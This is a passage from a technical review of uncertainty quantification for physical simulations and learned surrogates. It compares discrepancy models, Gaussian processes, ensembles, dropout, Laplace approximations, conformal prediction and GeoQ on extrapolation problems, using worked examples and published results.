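In the third state, the modellers have noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier mass on the same spring moves more slowly, so the damper absorbs energy more slowly and its temperature should vary less. The variation in c needed at a mass of 1 should therefore be more than enough at a mass of 5. With c varying randomly, the plausibility never fell below about 0.4 for the first mass, and the model agreed about as well with the data for the second. Values that high suggest the error bars are wider than necessary, which is consistent with the aim of being cautious.

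A separate fit to the data for a mass of 2 tested the hypothesis. The standard deviation of c fell from 0.041 to 0.023, as the hypothesis predicts. The model assigned a reasonable probability to the true maximum speed at a mass of 5.

The second and third states have the same equations and data and differ only in their explanation. A wrong explanation can still pass a check on two masses. Oliver and colleagues acknowledge that their process may not detect a false assumption in the trusted part or an unrecognised phenomenon.

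Nuclear engineers have tried something similar on real systems. Simulations of reactor cooling contain many formulas for heat transfer and friction, which developers tested in separate experiments. *A Comprehensive Survey of Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2021) describes an international benchmark, PREMIUM, in which teams from 16 institutions estimated the uncertainty of such formulas from one set of German experiments on reflooding an overheated core. French experiments then served as a blind test. Even with the uncertainty inside the model, the estimates differed widely between simulation codes and methods, mainly because the teams had no agreed procedure.

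### A beam that yields

A steel beam example shows how each method handles a change of regime. Suppose the model assumes that deflection is proportional to load, at 1 mm per kilonewton. In experiments at 1 to 5 kN, the measured deflections differ from the predictions by d = 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.10 mm. At 10 kN the steel has yielded, and the beam deflects by 16 mm instead of the predicted 10 mm.

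Roy and Oberkampf's regression gives U = 0.2 mm at 10 kN, although the error is 6 mm. The five values of d show no sign of yielding. The method can account for a regime change only if someone anticipates it. In the nozzle example, the boundary layer may become turbulent above the tested pressures, and Roy and Oberkampf represented that possibility as a range of radii in the model's inputs, outside the regression.

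A Gaussian process discrepancy fails in the same way. It learns corrections of about 0.1 mm at light loads, and at 10 kN its correction returns to zero with an error bar of similar size. Adding the constraint that yielding makes the deflection larger than predicted would give the correction the right sign, but estimating its size would still require knowledge of how steel yields.

In Oliver and colleagues' approach, the trusted part of the beam model is the balance of forces, and the unreliable part is the formula that stress is proportional to strain. At 10 kN the calculated strain is twice the largest strain in the experiments, so the formula is outside its tested range. This check does not give the size of the error, but it identifies the missing measurement, which is the stress in the steel at that strain. A laboratory could measure it by stretching a small sample of the same steel, without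 loading the beam.

The warning depends on the change occurring in the formula the engineers are monitoring. A slender beam can buckle sideways while the strain is still within the tested range. If the force-balance equations assume that the beam stays upright, the error is in those trusted equations, and the strain check will not detect it. For some formulas, it is also unclear which local variables define the tested range. Oliver and colleagues describe this as an open research problem.

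### Applying the methods to learned models

The area metric and its regression need only predictions and measurements, so they work for any surrogate. The assumption that the mismatch changes gradually is harder to defend, because a surrogate's error can start to grow at the edge of its training domain. For example, the ReLU network that learned x² between −1 and 1 continued as a straight line outside that range. Validation points inside the range would all have a mismatch near zero, so the regression would predict almost no error at x = 3, where the actual error is 4.

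One way around this is to estimate the two gaps separately. The gap between surrogate and reference model, S − R, needs no extrapolation if developers can run the reference model a few times at the application conditions. Only the gap between the reference model and reality, R − y, has to be extrapolated from experiments. Wu and colleagues also separate these errors, writing the total variance as the sum of terms for measurement error, the physical model's error and the surrogate's error. The surrogate term is zero when the original simulation replaces the surrogate.

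A regression also becomes impractical with many inputs. A linear fit needs more experiments than coefficients, so a surrogate with 30 inputs would need at least 32 validation conditions to produce a prediction interval. Replacing the inputs with a single distance from the data would reduce that number, but the error also depends on direction, as the electrochemical reactor tests showed.

A discrepancy function can improve a learned model's predictions between validation points, as it does for a physical model. But a network's weights have no physical meaning, so there is no equivalent of the friction argument that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan used to determine the direction of the error in their model of a machine. An engineer can add only knowledge about the output itself, such as the fact that a temperature cannot exceed that of the heat source.

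The embedded error term can be used only when the learned part of a model sits inside trusted equations. The Humboldt Glacier hybrid meets this condition because a conventional solver based on conservation of mass turns the network's velocities into ice thickness. An error term on the velocity could be fitted to observed speeds, and the solver would propagate it to the ice mass in 2100. Relying on the result would still require a reason to expect velocity errors in later decades to resemble those in the observed one. A network trained to predict the glacier's mass in 2100 directly from its current state has no intermediate velocity to compare with observations, so this kind of term can't be added to it.

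## Uncertainty estimates produced by the model itself

The methods in the previous section need experiments at several conditions. Many learned models also produce their own error bars, which a developer can calculate at any condition without a new measurement. This is attractive outside the validation domain, where measurements are scarce, but that scarcity makes the error bars hard to check.

Most of these methods rely on the fact that many different models fit the same training data about equally well. Where the predictions of these candidate models differ, some must be wrong. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) defines the estimated epistemic uncertainty at a condition x as the variance of h(x), where h is a model drawn at random from the candidates. The methods differ mainly in how they generate the candidates.

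If f is the true value at x and m is the candidates' average prediction, then

average of (h − f)² = variance of h + (m − f)².

The error bar covers only the variance. It leaves out (m − f)², the error the candidates share, which can be large even when they agree perfectly. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue that current methods understate epistemic uncertainty because they omit this bias, and that each method captures only some of the sources of variance.

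### Gaussian processes far from the data

For a Gaussian process, the candidates are all the functions that its covariance function allows and that agree with the data. The stationary covariance function introduced earlier depends only on the distance between two conditions. The variance formula subtracts from s² a term that depends on the covariances between x and the data points. These covariances go to zero as x moves away from the data, so the variance returns to s² and the prediction returns to the mean function.

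Suppose we fit a Gaussian process with mean zero and s = ℓ = 1 to the exact values of x² at x = −1, 0 and 1.

| x | True value | Prediction | Standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.13 | 0.72 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 25 |

The error bar almost stops growing two length scales past the data, while the error keeps growing. The limit s² reflects the assumption that the output varies around its mean by about the same amount everywhere. That may be reasonable for a quantity that fluctuates around a steady level, but not for one with a trend. Increasing s raises the limit, but the error bar still levels off.

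Error bars that widen outside the data are still a useful warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) produces this widening by putting a Gaussian process in each cell of a decision tree. Outside the data, an ordinary tree would give a constant with no warning.

Better extrapolation requires better assumptions about the region far from the data. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) illustrates the return to the mean with a sloping, oscillating function sampled at 15 points. It recommends using either a non-zero mean function or a covariance that does not fade with distance. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) estimates both the mean and the covariance from earlier cases of the same process, so the extrapolation follows their patterns. This requires earlier cases that reached the distant conditions, such as records of similar turbines at high load.

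The covariance function used here, often called the Gaussian kernel, can also make the error bar far too small. Functions drawn from such a process are analytic, so exact data on a short interval determine them everywhere. The variance at distant conditions therefore shrinks as exact data accumulate in one place. Three length scales from a tight cluster of exact data points, the standard deviation is 0.64s with ten points and 0.03s with twenty. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (2026) calls this kernel the most brittle of the common ones and notes that re-estimating s and ℓ does not fix the problem. Matérn kernels, which assume only limited smoothness, give larger variances. Allowing for noise in the data also weakens the effect.

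### Error bars for neural networks

An ensemble is the most direct way to generate candidates. The developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then uses the mean of their predictions as the forecast and the standard deviation as the error bar. A bootstrap ensemble also trains each network on a different random resample of the data. Both methods assume that the variation caused by randomness in training is about as large as the real uncertainty about the system.

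Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. During both training and prediction, each unit is switched off at random with probability p. Repeating the prediction with different units off gives a spread of outputs. Under certain conditions, this approximates a Bayesian calculation over the network's weights, but the width of the spread depends on p, which the developer chooses.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. It replaces the range of plausible weights by a Gaussian distribution around the trained values, whose width comes from how sharply the training loss curves there. For large networks, developers often apply it only to the last layer. If φ(x) lists the outputs of the last hidden layer and **Σ** is the covariance of the last-layer weights, then

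variance(x) = φ(x)ᵀ **Σ** φ(x).

This error bar has the same form as leverage, with learned features in place of the inputs, so the features determine how it behaves outside the data. ReLU features grow in proportion to distance from the data, and so does the error bar. The error of a ReLU network trained on x², however, grows with the square of the distance. Sigmoid features level off, so the error bar does too.

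Evidential learning trains a network to output the parameters of a probability distribution. In the usual version for regression, the network has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β. The prediction is γ, the estimated noise variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is β/(ν(α − 1)). The output ν acts as a count of the observations supporting the prediction. A single evaluation of the network gives the prediction and both variances, but nothing in the training data forces ν to be small at unfamiliar conditions.

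An ensemble requires the most training. In one neural-operator benchmark in *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (2026), it took over 100 minutes, compared with about 10 for dropout or Laplace. The ensemble's error bands contained 99.8% of the true values. Dropout's contained 99.0% but were about a third wider, and Laplace's contained 86.9% and were less than half as wide.

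### Why members can agree and be wrong

Suppose ten ReLU networks learn x² between −1 and 1, with their last breakpoints spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. Beyond the training range, each continues in a straight line with a slope between 1.8 and 2, so at x = 3 their predictions lie between 4.6 and 5, while the true value is 9. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.13, and the error of their average is 4.2, about thirty times larger. The networks agree because they all extrapolate in a straight line, and adding more of them would not change that agreement.

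Models trained on the same data can also share errors when their architectures differ. *MLIP Detective* (2026) uses AI agents to search for failures of interatomic potentials. One of these, MACE-MPA-0, gave anomalous energies for molecules on surfaces in 27 of 40 combinations within one block of materials and in none of 72 outside it. Another, SevenNet-Omni, has separate output channels for different training datasets. Switching it to the channel for the data behind MACE-MPA-0 changed its mean energy by 4.8 eV inside the block and by −0.02 eV outside. The anomaly depends on the training data, so the members of an ensemble trained on those data would probably agree on the anomalous energies.

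A third problem arises when a model's form cannot match the system, because plentiful data make the candidate parameters converge even though the model is still wrong. In O'Hagan's example of a machine with unmodelled friction, unlimited measurements reduced the standard deviation of the estimated efficiency to zero, but the estimate was wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) builds an ensemble from the individual training points. For each point, it looks for parameters that reproduce that point exactly while fitting the rest as well as possible. When the model's form is wrong, different points need different parameters, so the ensemble stays spread out however much data there is. For tungsten potentials, the ensemble's range bounded the errors on crystal properties, defects and energy barriers.

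### Ranking errors and stating their size

Suppose a surrogate's temperature predictions are wrong by 1, 2 and 10 K at three conditions. Error bars of 0.1, 0.2 and 1 K rank the conditions correctly but are ten times too small. An error bar of 6 K at all three is about the right size on average but doesn't show which prediction is worst. Correct ranking is enough for an engineer who wants to send the most doubtful cases back to the simulation, but deciding whether a blade could exceed its temperature limit requires error bars of the right size.

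*Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) reports that raw uncertainty estimates are often inaccurate and need to be corrected using held-out cases, as in conformal prediction. Multiplying every error bar by the same constant changes their sizes but not their ranking. The paper's method lets the multiplier vary with each atom's surroundings. A multiplier estimated inside the training domain will still be too small outside it if the error keeps growing there but the error bar levels off.

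### A flow surrogate under three shifts

Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) tested all five methods on one surrogate in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The surrogate replaces a simulation of individual molecules in a small box inside a larger, conventionally simulated flow. An autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the velocity field in the box, and a recurrent network predicts the next time step in compressed form.

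The training boxes lay in the wake of a cylinder, where vortices form. Ebert and colleagues prepared three other sets of boxes: one far from the training boxes, where the vortices decay, one in a steady flow between two plates, and one filled with random numbers. The table gives the probability that a method assigned higher uncertainty to a case from one of these shifted sets than to an unshifted test case. Random guessing would give 0.5. These results are for the autoencoder only.

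| Method | Decaying vortices | Flow between plates | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Ensemble of six | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

The Laplace approximation almost always gave a lower uncertainty for the flow between plates than for the familiar vortices, so its ranking was backwards. The Gaussian process operated on the compressed representation, where the flow between plates lies far from the training data.

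The ranking of the methods changed when Ebert and colleagues added the recurrent network. The Gaussian process scored 1.000 on all three sets and the evidential method 0.96 or more, while the ensemble fell to between 0.54 and 0.72. They attribute the fall to training all the recurrent networks with a single autoencoder and then running them with different ones.

Some of the other differences also reflect the chosen settings. Ebert and colleagues selected the Gaussian process's kernel and length scale to separate the shifted data as clearly as possible, which probably inflates its scores. They set the dropout probability to 0.001 to protect accuracy, so it dropped few units, and they applied Laplace to at most 30 weights.

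The scores also measure whether a method detects a shift, not an error. Flow between plates is simple, so a surrogate might predict it well. Ebert and colleagues warn that a Gaussian process can flag flows that the surrogate predicts well.

### Neural operators beyond their training range

Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, compared the uncertainty with the error itself. They trained Fourier neural operators to solve the heat equation from 400 examples with diffusivities between 1 and 5, then tested the models at higher diffusivities. The first number in each cell below is a ranking score, near 0 if the uncertainty tracks the error and near 1 or above if it does not. The second is a calibration error, which is 0 when stated coverage matches actual coverage.

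| Diffusivity in the test | Ensemble of ten | Last-layer Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 (training range) | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| 5–6 | 0.02 / 0.37 | 0.86 / 0.38 | 0.90 / 0.25 |
| 6–7 | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.84 / 0.47 | 0.90 / 0.37 |
| 7–8 | 0.03 / 0.37 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.44 |

The ensemble kept ranking errors almost perfectly while its mean squared error grew some 600-fold. Its calibration error nearly tripled as soon as the test left the training range. Between 5 and 6, the ensemble and Laplace had almost the same calibration error, although Laplace hardly ranked errors at all. The calibration error does not show whether the error bars were too wide or too narrow. In the plotted example from the largest shift, only the ensemble's band of three standard deviations contained the true solution.

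Mouli and colleagues explain the ensemble's advantage by comparing its members. Inside the training range, the members' internal values differed but their final outputs were nearly the same. Outside it, the outputs differed too. Laplace draws its candidates from close to one trained network, and they tend to behave alike. Mouli and colleagues also built a substitute that needs less computation, a single network with ten output layers and a penalty that pushes their weights apart. It ranked errors about as well as the ensemble.

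The ensemble did worse on a harder problem, a melting front that moves through the material. Its ranking score was 0.37 at the largest shift.

*Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) applies the Laplace approximation to a neural operator's internal frequency components instead of its last layer. In *Structure-preserving variational neural fields*, Prakash and Klasky (2026) argue that disagreement among ensemble members does not measure distance from the training data. They prefer methods modelled on Gaussian processes, whose variance stays near its prior value for inputs unlike the training data. This variance detects unfamiliar inputs better, but the limit s² still applies, so it cannot show how large the error on those inputs is.

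### When the spread falls as the error grows

Interatomic potentials allow a cleaner test, because researchers can move steadily away from the training data and calculate the true energy at each step. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this for carbon in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, using 4,788 configurations of diamond, graphite and graphene. They built four ensembles of 100 models, one each from bootstrap resampling, dropout, random starting weights, and snapshots of one network saved at intervals during training.

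On held-out configurations the errors were small and similar for all four. The bootstrap ensemble's uncertainty correlated most strongly with its error, but its force error bars were often too small. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect this was because many configurations were successive frames of the same simulation, so resampling them changed little. Dropout's uncertainty correlated less strongly with its error, but its error bars were about the right size or slightly too large.

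They then stretched and squeezed perfect crystals, by up to 10% at first and up to 20% for graphite and graphene. As the crystals left the training domain, the uncertainty at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened in all four ensembles and all forms of carbon. A graph neural network, SchNet, also gave error bars that were too small, and in some cases they levelled off. For diamond, most of the true energies fell outside the band of one standard deviation even near the normal spacing, because the perfect crystals hardly overlapped with the vibrating ones in the training data.

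The networks used tanh units, which flatten out for large inputs. Kurniawan and colleagues do not think this saturation fully explains the low uncertainty at an extreme compression of graphene. The last units were saturated there, but they were also saturated near the normal spacing, where the model was accurate. Raising the dropout probability from 0.1 widened the error bars, but at 0.8 the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

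*On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials* (2023) reports that an ensemble of 30 networks gave reasonable error bars for liquid silicon. In three solid phases, however, the uncertainty varied widely as the volume changed, while the error stayed large and almost constant.

An uncertainty estimate that ranks errors well can still miss unfamiliar structures if its threshold is too high. Shuang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, trained potentials for tungsten on 30 slightly deformed crystals and 30 tiny spheres, and tested them on structures with defects, none of which resembled the training set. The ensemble's uncertainty correlated strongly with the force error, but a threshold set from the training data flagged only 0.076% of the test structures as new, because the spheres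 were hard to fit and raised the threshold. Extrapolation grades flagged 75.4% of the structures, though they tracked the errors less closely.

### Where the estimates are useful

Under moderate shifts, uncertainty and error often rise together. In *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2022), both increased as the temperature of the test simulations rose from 300 to 1200 K. A density estimate based on one network's internal features predicted errors about as well as an ensemble of ten networks did.

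Ensembles also improve when their members differ more. In *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined eleven existing foundation potentials with different architectures, giving the more accurate ones more weight. On a test set of over a million structures, the rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the force error was 0.87. They also used this test set to choose the number of members, but on separate datasets the correlation was still 0.92 for metals and alloys and 0.88 for inorganic compounds. For one alloy, discarding fewer than 5% of the structures cut the typical force error from 10 to below 0.1 eV/Å. The link between disagreement and error was weaker for carbon.

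One of the potentials, Orb, has a built-in confidence estimate that also reached a correlation of 0.87, but it was much less useful for filtering out structures with large errors. With the force error kept below 0.06 eV/Å, the ensemble let a user accept about 80% of the structures, while Orb's confidence allowed only about 40%. At a given confidence level, Orb's force error could vary by a factor of up to 100.

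Liu and colleagues used disagreement among eleven foundation potentials to decide which structures needed a quantum-mechanical calculation. They ran the calculation where the potentials disagreed and used the potentials' own predictions elsewhere. A small, fast tungsten potential trained on these data was about as accurate as one trained entirely on quantum-mechanical data, and it needed only 4% of the calculations. This method would not detect errors common to all eleven potentials.

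Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026) present a method called PROBE in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*. It trains a small classifier on the internal features of a trained potential to predict whether the energy error will be above or below 1.64 kcal/mol, the median error in the training data. PROBE does not use disagreement between models. They tested it on 3.76 million held-out molecules, 60% of which had errors below that limit.

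PROBE correctly classified predictions as reliable or unreliable for 71.6% of the molecules. An ensemble of four potentials, with its spread split at the median, reached 57.6%, less than the 60% from calling every prediction reliable. The rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and the error was only 0.229. PROBE had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on known errors and the ensemble was not. PROBE was at least 90% confident for 24% of the molecules, and 93% of those classifications were correct.

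PROBE does not estimate how large an error is. So far it has been tested only on molecules from the same kinds of data as the training set, and Mehdi and colleagues expect it to do worse on chemical environments missing from that set.

They also used PROBE to choose new training data, adding a million molecules in each of two rounds. The potential's error fell by 16%, compared with 7% when they used the ensemble's spread instead. They describe this result as suggestive because they ran each strategy once and did not compare either with random selection.

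## Prediction intervals calibrated on held-out errors

Developers can correct error bars that are too wide or too narrow by using errors measured on cases left out of training. Conformal prediction does this, and under one condition its intervals have guaranteed coverage, however poor the surrogate is.

### Split conformal prediction

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, begin with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. The developer trains the surrogate on part of the data and keeps the rest as a calibration set. (Calibration here sets the width of an interval and changes no physical parameter.) For each of the n held-out cases, the developer records the absolute error |true value − prediction|, then sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − α, the half-width q of the interval is the error at position

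k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

The interval for a new case is the prediction ± q. With 100 held-out errors and 90% coverage, 0.9 × 101 = 90.9, so q is the 91st smallest error. If that error is 3.2 K and the surrogate predicts 650 K, the interval runs from 646.8 to 653.2 K.

Suppose q is the 91st smallest of 100 held-out errors. If a new case comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 101 errors. It stays within q if it takes one of the first 91 places, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. Setting q to the 90th smallest error would give only 89.1%.

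The same rule determines how many held-out errors a developer needs. With nine, a 90% interval uses the largest error. With eight, the rule requires the ninth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so the interval is infinite. A finite 99% interval requires at least 99 errors. Roy and Oberkampf's regression gave a finite interval from three experiments only because it assumed a straight-line trend with normally distributed scatter.

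The counting argument holds for any surrogate and any distribution of its errors, provided that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in whatever order they are listed. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a new case at a wind speed of 30 m/s is not exchangeable with held-out cases at speeds up to 20 m/s.

The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (Stent and Boullé, 2026) shows that, for independent cases, the coverage from a single set follows a Beta distribution. With 100 errors in the set, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, and about one set in twenty gives less than 85% coverage. With 500 errors, the standard deviation falls to 1.3 points.

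### When the mix of conditions changes

Coverage is also an average over cases. Suppose a surrogate predicts the temperature of a wall cooled by a flow, and 80% of the held-out cases have laminar flow and 20% turbulent flow. The errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 K in laminar flow and between 0 and 5 K in turbulent flow. A half-width of 2.5 K then covers every laminar case and half of the turbulent ones, which averages to 90%. An engineer who works only with turbulent flow gets 50% coverage. The table shows the effect of changing the share of turbulent cases.

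| Turbulent cases in use | Coverage of ±2.5 K | Half-width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2.5 K |
| 50% | 75% | 4.0 K |
| 100% | 50% | 4.5 K |

Calibrating each group separately solves the problem if the developer knows the groups in advance and has enough errors in each. This approach cannot extend to every individual input. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) cites proofs that a method that guarantees coverage at each individual input for any data distribution must give intervals of infinite expected length wherever the inputs vary continuously.

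### Weighting the held-out errors

Covariate shift is a change in how often each condition occurs, while the distribution of outputs at any given condition stays the same. If the output is a surrogate's error against a deterministic reference model, that distribution stays the same because the same inputs always give the same error. If the output is the surrogate's error against the real system, the distribution changes when a variable missing from the inputs has changed, such as the amount of ice on a wing.

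Under covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by giving each held-out error a weight, the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (probability density of x in use) / (probability density of x in the calibration set).

The new case also gets its weight w(x), with its error set to infinity because its true error is unknown. The half-width is the smallest q for which the held-out errors up to q carry at least 90% of the total weight. If half the cases in use are turbulent, each laminar error in the example has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each turbulent error has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. These weights raise the half-width from about 2.5 K to about 4 K.

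Weighting makes the result depend on fewer errors. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how many. For 80 laminar and 20 turbulent errors it is 64, so the coverage varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 64 unweighted errors.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested these intervals on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, with five inputs including frequency and angle of attack. They fitted a linear regression and calibrated its intervals on separate data, with a target of 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, unweighted intervals covered 90.2% of test cases from the original mix. When the test cases were resampled to favour low frequencies and thick boundary layers, coverage fell to 82.2%. Weighting the calibration errors correctly for this shift raised coverage to 90.8%.

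In practice nobody knows the correct weights, but one can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish calibration conditions from application conditions using only the inputs. If the classifier assigns probability p that a condition comes from the application, that condition's weight is p/(1 − p). On the airfoil data, weights estimated this way gave 91.0% coverage with either of two classifiers.

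### Where the calibration data have no support

The airfoil test drew its shifted cases from the same measurements, so none lay outside the calibrated region. The weighting rule shows what would happen there. The new case's share of the total weight is

w(x) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)).

If the new condition's share of the total weight exceeds 10%, the held-out errors have less than 90% of the weight, and the interval is infinite. The weights average about 1 over the calibration set, so 100 errors have a total weight of about 100. The interval is therefore infinite at any condition more than about 11 times as common in use as in calibration. With 1,000 errors, the limit is about 111 times.

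Where the calibration distribution has no probability, the ratio is infinite and no number of held-out errors helps. Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring the calibration distribution to give positive probability to every region that the application can reach. For a steel beam tested at 1 to 5 kN and used at 10 kN, the justified interval is infinite, which does not help the engineer.

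Estimated weights can hide a lack of similar calibration data. In about 2% of the cases in the airfoil experiment, one of the classifiers assigned a probability of 1 to a condition coming from the shifted set, which made the condition's weight infinite. Tibshirani and colleagues limited the classifier's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid numerical trouble, but this also keeps the weights finite where the classifier's output indicates that the calibration data contain nothing similar.

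In chemistry, Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) tested a larger shift in *KMM-CP*. They predicted properties such as toxicity for five sets of molecules, using the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre of each set as the test cases, and measured the average gap between target and actual coverage for targets from 50% to 90%. With random test cases the gap was at most 3.5 percentage points, but with the distant ones it reached 46 points on one dataset. Weights from a classifier cut the gap on a toxicity dataset from 41 to 7 points but raised it on an HIV dataset from 19 to 30. Their own method caps the weights and makes no prediction for the half of the molecules with the least support. Its gap was at most 1.5 points on three of the datasets but 21 points on the worst.

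### Results for neural operators

A neural operator predicts a whole field, so the developer has to reduce each field's errors to a single score before ranking the fields. Wang, Gang and Deng (2026), in *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations*, divide the error at each point by an estimate of the local uncertainty and keep the largest ratio in the field. An interval from this score has to contain all 40,960 values of a predicted flow at once. They used 800 simulated flows for training and 400 for calibration and testing. The table compares five sources for the local uncertainty at a target coverage of 90%.

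| Source of the local uncertainty | Coverage | Average half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with a copy trained on slightly noisy data | 90.08% | 3.29 |
| None (same width everywhere) | 90.13% | 3.91 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 90.09% | 4.05 |
| Dropout | 89.98% | 6.88 |
| Separate network trained to predict the error | 90.16% | 8.03 |

All five methods have the right coverage, but the widest intervals are more than twice as wide as the narrowest. The small dataset probably hurt the method with a separate network, because training that network left the surrogate only half of the 800 training flows. When Wang and colleagues removed two smoothing steps from the first method, coverage stayed near its target, but the average half-width at a 98% target grew to about 20 million. Correct coverage alone is little evidence that an interval is useful. They also reshuffled calibration and test flows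 from one pool 1,000 times, which guarantees exchangeability, so the results do not show how the methods perform under distribution shift.

Stent and Boullé use a less strict score, the factor by which they must multiply a second network's error estimate to cover 90% of the points in a field. They aim to reach that coverage in 90% of fields. For flow through porous material and for a turbulent flow, coverage matched the target when the test fields came from the same dataset. Neural operators can run on a finer grid than the one used in training, and developers often present this as an advantage. But when Stent and Boullé calibrated an operator for the porous material on coarse grids and ran it directly on a finer one, coverage was zero for every coarse grid they tried, although the materials came from the same distribution as before.

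Chin (2026), in *Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier*, widens the interval wherever the prediction violates the governing equation. Without distribution shift, coverage was 89–91% on six problems in heat conduction, structures and fluid flow. Chin also chained three operators, using a predicted electromagnetic field to predict temperature and the predicted temperature to make a structural prediction. The later stages had been calibrated on true input fields, and their coverage fell by 58 percentage points when they received predicted ones. Random disturbances of the same size reduced coverage much less, which suggests that the structure of the upstream errors matters as well as their size. The evidence on chaining comes from a single chain, and the first version of the paper contained an invalid theorem about chains.

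Predicting later times breaks exchangeability as well. *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs* (Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier, 2026) studies surrogates calibrated at one time and used at a later one. A known theorem guarantees that coverage after a shift is at least the target minus a distance between probability distributions. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

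In their simplest example, the whole field drifts upwards at a constant rate c. If the field varies independently at each of p grid points with a standard deviation of 1, the distance is

d = 2Φ(c|t₁ − t₂| √(p/2)) − 1,

where t₁ and t₂ are the two times and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a total drift of 0.1. With one grid point, d is 0.06 and a 90% interval still has a guaranteed coverage of about 84%. With 100 grid points, d is 0.52 and the guarantee falls to about 38%. With 1,000 there is no guarantee left. A drift too small to notice at one point becomes unmistakable when a thousand points all move the same way.

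For linear equations with a normally distributed starting field, Stiller and colleagues can calculate the exact weights, which restores the guarantee at every later time. On a fine grid, however, the weighted intervals become infinite. Stiller and colleagues prove that for the continuous heat equation the distance between any two different times is 1, however close they are. They advise calibrating on a coarser grid or only on the part of the field that matters. This advice favours calibrating the quantity of interest directly when it is a single number.

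### GeoQ: learning how the error grows with distance

Conformal intervals take the size of past errors and assume that new errors will resemble them. Nguyen, Serino and colleagues (2026), in *GeoQ*, instead train a network to predict how much the error grows as a new condition moves away from the data. The method, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, leaves the surrogate itself unchanged. Its estimate for a new condition x is

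estimated error = average error at the nearest data points + g(displacement, spacing).

The displacement is the vector from the nearest data points to x, and the spacing is the average distance from x to its 20 nearest neighbours. The function g is the trained network, whose output cannot be negative.

Nguyen and colleagues train the network g on errors measured at a distance from the data. To get these errors, they divide the training data into clusters, leave out one cluster, train a copy of the surrogate on the others and measure its errors on the missing cluster. They repeat this for each cluster, which gives a list of displacements, spacings and increases in error. The loss for g penalises an underestimate 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so g learns to predict a value that about 95% of the increases stay below.

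To check whether g was trained on similar inputs, GeoQ then computes a support score, the average distance from the new displacement and spacing to the closest ones in the training list. If this score is larger than those of 95% of the list's own entries, GeoQ flags the estimate as unsupported.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on four problems with a target coverage of 95%. The first was a curve with one input, with the surrogate trained on the middle half of the range and tested on all of it. The second was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaos, with predictions twice as long as those used in calibration. The third was a weather forecast for the ten days after a 150-day training period. The last was a shock wave hitting the boundary between two gases, tested on a cluster of starting shapes absent from training.

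| Problem | Ensemble, all cases | Split conformal, all cases | GeoQ, all cases | Share of cases supported | GeoQ, supported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve with one input | 48.7% | 49.0% | 80.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
| Chaotic equation | 71.8% | 84.0% | 86.8% | 90.0% | 89.1% |
| Weather | 68.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% | 100% | 90.2% |
| Shock wave | 99.7% | 99.0% | 100% | 95.9% | 100% |

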